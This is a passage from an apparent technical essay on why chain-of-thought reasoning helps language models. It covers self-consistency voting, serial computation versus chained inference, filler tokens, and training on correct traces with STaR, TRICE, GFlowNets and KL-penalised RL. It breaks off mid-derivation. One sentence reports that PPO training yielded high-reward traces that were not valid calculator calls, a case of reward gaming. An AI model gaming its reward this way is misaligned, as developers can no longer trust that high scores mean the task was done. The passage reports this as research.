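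The power distribution raises the probability of each whole text to a power α above 1 and rescales. Hu and colleagues describe this as applying a temperature below 1 to the whole text, and note that lowering the temperature of each token, the usual practice, only approximates it. Favouring likely texts can reverse which answer is likelier. In the example, α = 3 raises the probability of the miscounting trace, already the likeliest, from 0.40 to 0.52, so its answer, 12, becomes the likelier one.

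In general, the power distribution is not a posterior, because it doesn't condition on any evidence. One can split P(z | x)^α into P(z | x) × P(z | x)^(α−1) and call the second factor a likelihood, but it is only the model's own probability again. A contrived exception is α = 2, where the power distribution is the distribution of a trace given that a second, independent draw is identical. That coincidence adds no information about the question beyond what the model already had. Sampling from the power distribution may still improve a model's answers if the model tends to give sound reasoning a higher probability than unsound reasoning, but the improvement would depend on the model and wouldn't follow from Bayes' rule.

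### When an ordinary trace contains a posterior over causes

The same trace can be a prior sample with respect to the answer and a posterior sample with respect to a cause. Suppose the question describes the dead machine and its click, and every trace settles on one faulty part. The probability that a trace settles on the fuse is the sum of P(z | x) over all traces that do. If the model has learned how often each fault occurs together with each symptom, this sum is P(fuse | click), or 0.5. The model then samples from the posterior over causes by generating text from left to right, without weighting or rejecting any traces.

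A chain of thought can count as a draw from P(h | x) only if the question contains evidence about a cause, the trace names a cause, and the model has learned the joint distribution. A trace that mentions all three parts of the machine and then advises the customer to buy a new one may be sensible, but it doesn't count as a draw because it doesn't select a cause.

It is harder to establish whether a model has learned the joint distribution, and Hu and colleagues give an example of a model failing a much easier test. They told an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, that a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 would follow. The integers it produced were far from uniform. After they trained the model to match the uniform distribution, its output was almost perfectly uniform, so the network could represent the distribution. GPT-J is old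 and weak, and it wrote no chain of thought in this test, but the example shows that a model can sample from the wrong distribution even when its prompt states the right one.

Even when all the conditions hold, the trace may contribute nothing. If it opens with "the fuse has blown", the model has chosen the cause much as it would have in an immediate answer, and the rest of the text only elaborates. If a model's immediate answers already followed the posterior, traces would not improve them, because averaging over the traces would give the same probabilities. Thinking longer can therefore bring the answers closer to the posterior only if the immediate answers were a poor approximation to what the model's own knowledge implies.

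### Self-consistency as Monte Carlo marginalisation

Nobody can compute the sum over traces, but a user can estimate it by drawing several traces and counting their final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It returns the most common answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. They expected it to work because a hard problem usually has several correct routes to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to answers that differ from one another.

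"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" gave each model a few worked examples, sampled 40 traces per question, and compared the most common final answer with the answer from a single greedy trace. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten traces were usually enough to get most of the gain. These models are long out of date, but the paper's comparison of voting with searching for the most likely text is still informative.

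On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Wang and colleagues tested UL2-20B with beam search, which looks for a probable text by extending several of the best partial texts at once. Keeping ten partial texts instead of one lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 16.1%, whereas voting over ten sampled texts instead of using one raised it from 19.7% to 25.3%. This model was close to guessing, so the result is weak evidence on its own. However, a version of GPT-3 showed a similar pattern, in which choosing the most probable of the sampled texts improved accuracy much less than a vote over the same number of samples.

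Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its text. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, this gave 59.9% accuracy, far below the 74.4% of a plain vote. The formula suggests that this weighting counts probability twice, because probable traces already turn up more often in a random sample. The probabilities of long texts can also differ by orders of magnitude, so one trace can outweigh all the others. When they corrected the weights for length, the weights became nearly equal and accuracy rose to 74.1%.

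An answer's share of the vote is a Monte Carlo estimate of its probability. If an answer has probability p, its share among K independent traces has variance p(1 − p)/K, as Nicolini notes. In the repair-count example, the typical error in the share of 15 is about 0.15 with ten traces and 0.05 with a hundred. The majority picks the more probable answer more reliably as the number of votes grows.

| Votes | Majority for 15 | Majority for 12 |
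|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that, when the right answer is the most likely one, the number of votes this takes grows as the inverse square of the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. The gap of 0.2 here requires on the order of 25 votes, while a gap of 0.02 would require on the order of 2,500.

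### Sampling noise and shared bias

Now suppose the question also says that the workshop closes on Wednesdays, but the model tends not to account for this and writes the same three traces with the same probabilities. The right answer is now 12, which a single trace gives 40% of the time and a vote over 101 traces gives 2% of the time. All the votes come from the same P(y | x), so adding votes brings the observed shares closer to P(y | x) but can't change P(y | x). If a wrong answer has the highest probability, the vote converges on it.

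In self-consistency, voting converges towards the true answer only when the model's most likely answer is true. Some descriptions of the method omit this condition. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025), for example, correctly calls it a Monte Carlo estimator of the answer distribution, but adds that voting converges towards the true answer.

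Bay and Yearick measured how much this matters using a public set of samples in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open-weight model, attempted each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, so the vote missed many right answers that the model had sampled.

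The same data support the idea that mistakes scatter. The model got more than half of its attempts right on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45%. On the 25% that make up the difference, the right answer won with less than half of the votes because the rest were split among many wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers, so voting may be less useful for them.

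*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports results consistent with this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples instead of taking one raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because accuracy on some of the other questions increased greatly, by up to 66 or 70 percentage points.

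High agreement among the traces is good evidence about P(y | x), but how well it predicts whether the answer is correct depends on the model and the questions. Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. On Bahuguna's harder questions it was a poor guide. In the group with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

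Newer models have less to gain from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that gains now level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. It attributes the fall to noise on problems the model had already solved. That seems unlikely, since extra votes should make the result on a solved problem more stable. More plausibly, the larger samples exposed problems on which the most likely answer was wrong.

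Longer reasoning also changes P(y | x), while voting only estimates it for a given way of generating traces. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which the model got fewer than half of its attempts right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

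The remaining errors were also more alike with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from Qwen3-32B to the same problem matched was 0.30 with reasoning off and 0.49 with it on. This chance rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Nine of them had enough data to compare only problems that the model often got wrong in both modes, and it rose in all nine, so the increase isn't only because the remaining problems are harder. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer problems for a vote to correct, but makes the wrong answers on those problems harder to outvote. Across eight models on MATH-500, these two effects roughly cancelled out, and going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned.

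Althoubi then tried to improve on the plain vote by weighting each answer by signs of the model's confidence, such as the probability of its tokens or the length of the trace. None of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably did better. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that more varied samples help a system that can identify a right answer among them, but help a vote only if they make the right answer the most common.

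Bay and Yearick, Bahuguna and Althoubi all sampled from open-weight models far smaller than the strongest current systems, so their percentages may not apply to those systems. The limit on voting follows from the law of large numbers, so it holds for any model.

Polling different models can cancel a bias that only one has, but models often share biases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which one.

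## Why intermediate steps help: chained inferences or added computation

A trace contains no new data, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same while it writes. An ideal reasoner would therefore gain nothing from writing one. Real models do gain, and researchers have two main explanations. The first is that the model learned the relations it needs in short pieces, and the trace joins them. The second is that a network can perform only a limited number of operations in a row before it has to produce a token, and a trace lets it perform more. Both could be true, and neither requires the model to sample rival explanations and discard the bad ones.

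### Relations between things that never appear together

Suppose a model learns from repair reports. Some describe damp sheds and corroded contacts, others describe corroded contacts and breakdowns, and none mentions both a damp shed and a breakdown. We ask the model how likely a machine from a damp shed is to break down within a year. Write A for the damp shed, B for corroded contacts and C for a breakdown. The rules of probability give

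P(C | A) = Σ P(C | A, B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the two cases, corroded and not corroded. If damp causes breakdowns only through corrosion, the shed gives no further information once we know the state of the contacts. We can then replace P(C | A, B) with P(C | B):

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A).

The reports contain enough to estimate both factors. If 90% of machines from damp sheds have corroded contacts, and 90% of corroded machines and 10% of the others break down, then the breakdown rate for machines from damp sheds is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has never seen A and C together may instead give the breakdown rate for all machines, which is 0.5 if half of them are corroded.

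In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that traces help by letting a model chain inferences. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital and its pages on cities describe the climate, so a model does better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

They also prove a simple version of the claim. The variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, and the model trains only on neighbouring pairs. The training objective includes a term that pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities. For two variables that never appeared together, nothing opposes this pull, so the best immediate prediction under this objective gives every value the same probability. For neighbours, the best prediction lies between the truth and equal probabilities. Chaining the predictions for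 neighbours also gives a result in between, so it is closer to the truth than the immediate prediction. In our example, suppose the pull turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.2. The chain then gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is too low but better than 0.5.

### Training on fragments of a network

To test the idea in a less tidy setting, Prystawski and colleagues used Bayes nets, which are diagrams with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences and a probability table for each variable. They made ten nets, each with 100 binary variables. For each net, they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch on a million samples, each listing some of the variables and their values. They chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables, never included both members of a pair in the same sample, and later asked the transformer for the probability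 of one member given the other.

The model either answered immediately or generated other variables first. In one variant it chose these variables itself, in another the experimenters chose the ones that link the pair, and in the last they chose irrelevant ones. They averaged the answers over ten traces. They also varied what the training samples showed, as the table describes. The table's second column gives the mean squared error of immediate answers on strongly related pairs that the experimenters had not separated. The third gives the share of traces whose variables captured all the influence of one member of a separated pair on the other.

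| Training samples | Error on other pairs | Complete links | Do steps help on the separated pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neighbourhoods of the net | 0.003 to 0.004 | 70% | Yes |
| Neighbourhoods taken from a different net | 0.052 to 0.056 | 34% | Little or not at all |
| Nearly all variables at once | 0.013 | 69% | Little or not at all |

With the right neighbourhoods, the model's own steps worked about as well as the ideal steps, and irrelevant steps didn't help. There were as many irrelevant steps as ideal ones, so extra tokens alone can't explain the gain. The samples in the last row also lacked the separated pairs, yet steps made no real difference there, so a missing pair isn't enough to make steps useful. A model that learned from neighbourhoods and used steps was accurate after about 120 million tokens of training. A model that saw nearly complete samples, including the 25 pairs,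 needed over three times as much training to do as well with immediate answers.

This is some of the best evidence that writing a trace can bring a model's answers closer to a known conditional probability, as the distributional claim requires. But the procedure is simpler than most accounts of posterior sampling suggest. The trace is a chain of amortised guesses, each drawn from what the model learned about neighbouring variables, and the model never goes back to reject one. Within a training condition, longer traces were not noticeably more accurate, so the benefit came from including the right variables rather than from longer reasoning. The experimenters also deliberately chose strongly related pairs of variables, because when the relation is weak, a variable's overall rate is already close to its conditional probability.

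*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found a similar effect in a larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model was taught invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. Without a trace, it failed completely if it had learned the two facts from separate documents, but sometimes succeeded if they had appeared in the same document or in the prompt.

Traces also help with questions that need only one fact and no chained inferences. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) studied facts that models had stored but could not produce immediately. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of these by thinking, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) observes that traces for simple questions often mention related facts, and proposes that these prime the model to retrieve the answer. Such priming resembles the locality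 explanation because the trace supplies a context closer to the one in which the model learned the answer, but it is better described as recall than as inference about a hidden cause.

### The Bayesian theorem for worked examples

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, prove a result that seems to support the Bayesian account more directly. They study prompts that contain several solved examples followed by a new question. Suppose the examples are "the US = 2" and "France = 66", and the question is "Japan = ?". The task is to double the country's telephone code, which is hard to guess from two answers but much easier if the first example reads "the US has area code 1, so the answer is 2".

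In their model, the hidden variable is the task, θ. Someone draws a task from a prior, and the task then determines how each example unfolds, with every step depending on the earlier steps, the task and some random noise. If a language model has learned this process perfectly, its answer y to a question x has the probability

P(y | prompt) = Σ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | prompt),

where the sum runs over tasks. The model acts as if it had worked out a posterior over tasks from the examples, answered the question under each task and averaged the answers. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging.

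For a finite set of tasks, Hu, Zhang and colleagues also bound the error, with one part of the bound due to imperfect training and the other to uncertainty about the task. The second part shrinks in proportion to e^(−λn), where n is the number of examples and λ measures how easy it is to distinguish the true task's examples from those of other tasks. With λ = 0.5, five more examples shrink it about twelvefold. They prove that, averaged over tasks, including intermediate steps in the examples is at least as good as leaving them out, because extra evidence can't make an ideal Bayesian do worse on average.

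The exact equality requires strong assumptions. The training text must come from the process just described and be unlimited, the network must be able to represent the resulting distribution, and the prompt must be possible under that distribution. With finite training data, the result is approximate.

In the theorem, the evidence is the set of examples that the user supplies, and the hidden variable is the kind of problem they illustrate, so the theorem does not describe sampling explanations in a trace. The model's own trace does not appear in the formula, because the probability of the answer already sums over all the steps that the model might write. A perfect predictor would give the answer the same probability without writing any steps. The theorem therefore explains why it helps to show a model worked steps, but not why it helps the model to write them. It also does not cover reasoning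 models, which need no worked examples and whose training with verifiable rewards moves them away from the distribution of the training text.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much the content of the steps can matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to add or subtract the longitudes of cities, so that "London − Lagos" is −3. It got 59.5% of 200 questions right when its ten examples gave only answers, and 81.5% when they spelled out the longitudes. When the examples contained true but irrelevant facts about a city's population, accuracy fell to 2.5%. Including both longitudes after the irrelevant facts brought it back to 80%. The population facts may have led the model to infer the wrong task, which would fit the theory, or they may simply have distracted it.

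### More operations in series

The rival explanation is that intermediate steps help by letting the model do more computation in sequence. To produce a token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in one pass when each depends on the result of the last. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass through the whole stack, so a trace of T tokens lets it perform about T passes in sequence.

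Someone following a list of 200 instructions for rearranging five cups in a row can write down the order after each instruction, and then only has to apply one rearrangement at a time to a known order. A model that answers immediately has to combine all 200 within its fixed number of layers.

Complexity theorists study this by asking which problems a network can solve as the question gets longer. Without a reasoning trace, transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to argue that traces let transformers solve arithmetic problems that they probably could not solve otherwise. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain depends on the length of the trace.

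| Steps allowed for a question of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most what a program can do with logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Among other things, simulate any finite-state machine |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads a sequence one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, moves to one of a fixed number of states, as in the cup problem. The claim that these rows differ depends on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. The positive results also assume slightly idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist without showing that training finds them.

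In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on plentiful synthetic data for composing permutations (the cup problem), squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating logic circuits. The networks needed very many layers or failed altogether without a trace, but succeeded with a trace once they had more than a few layers. On modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, a single layer was enough for the simplest case even without a trace.

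Newer work is consistent with this picture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a trace inside TC⁰, while those with an unlimited trace can simulate any computer program. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews networks that run their layers repeatedly before producing a token. These networks can perform any deterministic computation that a trace with the same number of steps allows. So if the serial explanation is right, the steps don't have to be text, let alone text about candidate explanations.

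Intermediate steps help in long multiplication even though there is no uncertain cause to infer. To multiply 347 by 286, a model can write the partial products 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400 and add them to get 99,242. But this example supports the serial explanation less strongly than the cup problem does. Integer multiplication lies in TC⁰, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes, so a large enough network of fixed depth could do it in one pass. A particular model may still be too small or have learned no such method, but the theorems don't prove that it needs a trace.

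### Dots in place of words

If a trace helps by adding computation, meaningless text might help too. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this with a 34-million-parameter transformer. The model had to decide whether any three items in a list of digit groups added up to zero, ignoring carries. It reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots between the question and the answer, but failed without them.

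Because the dots are fixed in advance, they can't pass on a result as a written number can. They give the network more positions in which to work in parallel, but don't raise the limit on operations in series. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler tokens therefore remains in TC⁰. Their network also learned to use the dots only when its training included written solutions that broke the problem into independent parts. It didn't learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

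Some later models do benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 small systems of equations and asked for the answer without written reasoning. Filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek and from 18% to 36% for Kimi. On another task, counting upwards or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences worked less well. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained little on one task and nothing on addition.

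Brauer and colleagues also read intermediate values of the calculation from the network's internal states at the filler positions. When they copied those states from one question to another, the answer to the second question moved towards the answer to the first. With filler, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as in an immediate answer, but spread over more positions. With a written derivation, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. They made this last comparison on a single task, and the method requires access to internal states, so outsiders cannot repeat it on closed models.

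These results show that extra tokens can provide part of their benefit without any written explanation, true or false, but not how large that part is in ordinary reasoning. Extra tokens can also do harm, as when GPT-4's performance dropped sharply on the city problem with irrelevant facts.

### Decoding without random draws

Traces help even under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. GPT-4's improvement from 59.5% to 81.5% came at temperature zero, and the theoretical analyses by Li and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal treat each step as a deterministic choice. Random sampling of traces therefore can't fully explain why they help.

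In the damp shed example, sampling improves on a greedy trace only when enough sampled traces are averaged. The greedy trace assumes the contacts are corroded, and the model then gives a breakdown a probability of 0.9, much closer to the correct 0.82 than the immediate guess of 0.5. A single sampled trace gives 0.9 most of the time but 0.1 when it draws clean contacts, so its typical error is 0.24, three times that of the greedy trace. Averaging ten sampled traces reduces this to about 0.08, the same as the greedy error, and more traces reduce it further. Prystawski and colleagues likewise found that their networks' error was high with few samples and fell quickly with more.

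The greedy error doesn't shrink, and it can be serious. In the repair-count example, the most likely trace led to the wrong answer, while a vote over many sampled traces gave the right one.

A defender of the sampling account could add that computers normally run Monte Carlo methods with pseudo-random numbers, which are deterministic. A greedy trace could likewise work through several candidates in one text and return to the better ones more often. This is possible, but the evidence for it has to come from the trace itself, since greedy decoding supplies no randomness.

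### Calculation as inference with a one-point posterior

Another reply is that calculation is Bayesian inference, with a posterior that puts all its probability on one answer. Given the question "17 × 24", the probability of 408 is 1 and that of every other number is 0. This is correct, and it lets the theory cover arithmetic without an exception. A model that has not yet done the calculation may well spread its probability over several numbers, and a trace can then shift that probability towards 408.

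But the reply doesn't explain why the trace helps. The posterior was already concentrated on 408 before the model wrote anything, so the model had the evidence it needed but lacked computation. Bayes' rule determines the right answer but not how many steps a network needs to reach it. The example also can't distinguish a sampler from a calculator, because with all the probability on one answer, a perfect version of either would return 408 every time.

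However, a model might still use search to solve a problem with only one correct answer. To find the two primes whose product is 8,633, it might propose divisors and reject those that fail until it reaches 89 × 97, even though the posterior again has only one point.

### Tasks that separate the explanations

Existing experiments show that neither main explanation covers everything. Prystawski and colleagues kept the network and the questions the same, changed only the training samples, and found that intermediate steps helped with some samples but not others. A limit on serial computation can't explain that difference, since the network had the same number of layers throughout. Li and colleagues trained networks on plenty of examples of the exact task, so missing combinations in the training data can't explain why all but very deep networks still failed when they didn't write out intermediate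 steps.

The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If a model needs a trace because two facts never appeared together in its training data, training on documents that contain both should reduce that need. If the model lacks serial steps, more documents should do little, but extra layers or repeated passes through the same layers should help. Filler dots should help only if the missing computation can run in parallel.

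Neither remedy tests whether a model samples explanations. A task that tests this needs both a long calculation and an uncertain cause. Suppose a biased coin chooses between two options for the first rearrangement of the five cups, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and 200 known instructions follow. There are two possible final orders. A model that uses its trace to sample a history should give one order in about 70% of its answers and the other in about 30%. A model that works out the probabilities and reports the more likely order would give the same answer every time. Both models need the serial steps and would beat an immediate guess, so only the distribution of answers over many runs could distinguish them.

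## Training on correct answers as a form of conditioning

During training, the developer usually knows the correct answer y, so a program can select the traces that reach y and train the model to write more like them. Ideally, the trained model sees only the question x but writes traces z as if it were sampling from P(z | x, y) instead of P(z | x). How close real training comes to this depends mostly on the training objective and on how the program finds good traces.

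### The gradient is an average over right traces

Suppose a developer has questions with known answers but no worked solutions. A natural aim is to raise log P(y | x), the logarithm of the total probability of the right answer. Training does this in small steps along the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. If each trace fixes its own answer, P(y | x) is the sum of P(z | x) over the traces that end in y. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity, so ∇P(z | x) = P(z | x) × ∇ log P(z | x), and

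∇ log P(y | x) = Σ [P(z | x) / P(y | x)] × ∇ log P(z | x),

where the sum again runs over the traces that end in y. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is P(z | x, y). The gradient is therefore the average of ∇ log P(z | x) over traces from the posterior given the answer. To follow it, a program can draw traces from that posterior and make each one more probable.

In the repair-count example, the wrong trace has probability 0.40, and the two right traces have probabilities 0.35 (multiplying) and 0.25 (adding). If the model has one adjustable score per trace, the gradient for each score is the trace's posterior probability minus its current probability. The gradient is −0.40 for the wrong trace and +0.23 and +0.17 for the right ones.

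### STaR and TRICE

The self-taught reasoner (STaR), which Zelikman and others introduced in 2022, is a crude form of this conditioning. The model attempts each training question with greedy decoding, and the program keeps the traces that end in the right answer. When the model fails, the program can show it the answer and ask for a trace that leads there. The program then trains the model on the kept traces and repeats the cycle.

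Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, point out several weaknesses in STaR. Its greedy decoding produces little variety, and it trains for so long on one set of traces that the model memorises them. It also approximates the gradient of P(y | x) instead of log P(y | x), which multiplies each question's contribution by P(y | x). A question that the model gets right 1% of the time therefore has 1% of the weight it would have with the logarithm, so the model may never learn to solve it.

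The paper's own method, TRICE, uses a Markov chain to sample from the posterior. It stores one trace for each question, initially drawn using a prompt that may include the answer. At each step, it draws a new trace from the current model without giving it the answer. If the new trace gives the correct answer y, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the old one stays. This is Metropolis-Hastings with proposals that don't depend on the current state. The acceptance ratio simplifies to the new trace's probability of giving y divided by the old one's, which is 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for a wrong one. TRICE then trains the model to make the stored traces more probable, skipping questions that have no correct trace. A refinement also makes the wrong proposals less probable, which reduces the noise in the gradient.

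A stored trace changes every 1/P(y | x) steps on average, or every five steps for a question the model gets right 20% of the time. The model changes in the meantime, so the stored traces come from a slightly outdated posterior.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a closed Google model, using GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a set of vectors placed before the prompt. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding for versions that needed no human-written solutions.

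| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no traces | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Several draws per question, keeping the right ones | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE with the refinement | 72.8% | 74.7% |

On GSM8K, plain rejection sampling did slightly better than TRICE. Since both methods are meant to sample from the same posterior, the results support training on traces that reach the right answer more clearly than they support using the Markov chain. Training on human-written GSM8K solutions gave an accuracy of only 58.6%, perhaps because much of the training taught the model to imitate their style. Phan and colleagues scored only final answers, and saw some right answers with wrong reasoning.

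### Keeping every right trace in proportion

A high P(y | x) doesn't determine how a model divides its probability among the right traces. A model that always multiplies 3 by 5 can be as accurate as one that sometimes adds. Gradient steps also favour whichever right trace is already more probable. If we train the model in the three-trace example with very small gradient steps until it is right 99% of the time, 77% of its right traces multiply and 23% add. In the original model's posterior, the shares were 58% and 42%.

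Hu and colleagues aim to sample traces in proportion to their posterior probability under the original model. They use a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a training method that makes a model produce each object with a probability proportional to a given reward. The reward is the original model's joint probability of the trace and the right answer, which is proportional to the posterior. For pairs of points along a trace, the loss is the squared difference between the logarithm of a ratio of the trained model's probabilities and the logarithm of the corresponding ratio of rewards. The sum over all traces, which is intractable, cancels in these ratios. The loss is zero on every trace only if the model samples traces in proportion to their reward.

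For reasoning tasks, the trained network receives the question without the answer, so this is amortised inference, and the network has to generalise to new questions. Hu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J in two small experiments. In one, the task was to classify statements from film reviews as subjective or objective, by majority vote over ten traces. With 10 labelled examples, the GFlowNet model scored 71.4% and ordinary training on the labels scored 64.3%. With 50 examples, ordinary training was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 87.7%.

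The other experiment involved addition and subtraction with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. The training data had 50 worked solutions and 1,000 questions with answers.

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (longer than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

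PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward, produced high-reward traces that were not even valid calls to the calculator. This happened because the reward was based on the original model's probabilities, which could not be used to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. RLVR rewards checked answers instead, so this comparison provides little evidence of how a GFlowNet would perform against RLVR.

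In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) extend the method to questions about images, where traces run to about 1,000 tokens. Computing a reward at every token would be too slow, so they compute it at every eighth token and interpolate. They also discard sampled traces that score too far below a reference trace from a stronger model. This stops the model from drifting into meaningless text, but the training no longer controls the probabilities of the discarded traces.

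At test time, Sun and colleagues' system samples several traces and scores each answer by an estimate of its total probability. With this scoring, the GFlowNet version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, scored 68.4% on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with images, and a version trained to imitate solutions scored 64.4%. When they instead picked the single answer with the highest likelihood, the GFlowNet version fell to 62.2%, below the original model's 63.7%. The training seems to help mainly when a later step combines the varied traces well.

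### Giving a second model the answer

All these methods need the model to find traces that reach the correct answer, which is slow on hard questions. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, TRICE needs about 1,000 steps to find each new trace. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) gives this inefficiency as a reason to show the model the answer when sampling traces.

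Variational inference provides a way to do so. It approximates a posterior by adjusting a distribution q that is easy to sample from. Here q is a second language model that sees both the question and the answer. Its distance from another distribution is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For any q,

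log P(y | x) ≥ average over q of log P(y | x, z) − KL(q ‖ P(z | x)).

The first term on the right rewards traces that lead to the correct answer. The second penalises traces that the first model would be unlikely to write without seeing that answer. The gap between the two sides is exactly KL(q ‖ P(z | x, y)), so the best q is the posterior. In the repair-count example, log P(y | x) is log 0.6, or −0.51. If q always multiplies 3 by 5, the bound is log 0.35, or −1.05. If q gives the two traces that lead to the correct answer probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42, the bound rises to −0.51 and the gap is zero.

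Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply this to long traces in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. They found that a model with access to the answer tends to copy it into the trace, so they first train that model on traces written without the answer, weighting each by how often it leads to a correct answer. That model then writes new traces, which they weight and use to train the final model. The exact weights vary too much when traces run to thousands of tokens, so they use a substitute that adds some bias.

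The experiments used the open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Base and about 17,000 problems with solutions by stronger models. Training the model to imitate those solutions gave an average score of 51.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, and adding the new traces raised it to 55.7%. When the second model did not see the answers, the average was 48.2%, so the gain did not come merely from having more traces. *ReGuLaR* (2026) uses a similar bound to train models that reason in hidden states instead of text.

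### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning can also be a form of conditioning, although it is usually described as maximising reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model before this stage of training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising reward with this penalty is equivalent to approximating a posterior. Their paper is about training on human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any reward.

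Let p0 be the base model's distribution over traces, p the trained model's, and r(z) the reward for a trace with its answer. Training maximises

J(p) = average over p of r(z) − β × KL(p ‖ p0),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a target p*(z) = p0(z) × e^(r(z)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(z) = β log p*(z) − β log p0(z) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the terms in p0 and leaves

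J(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

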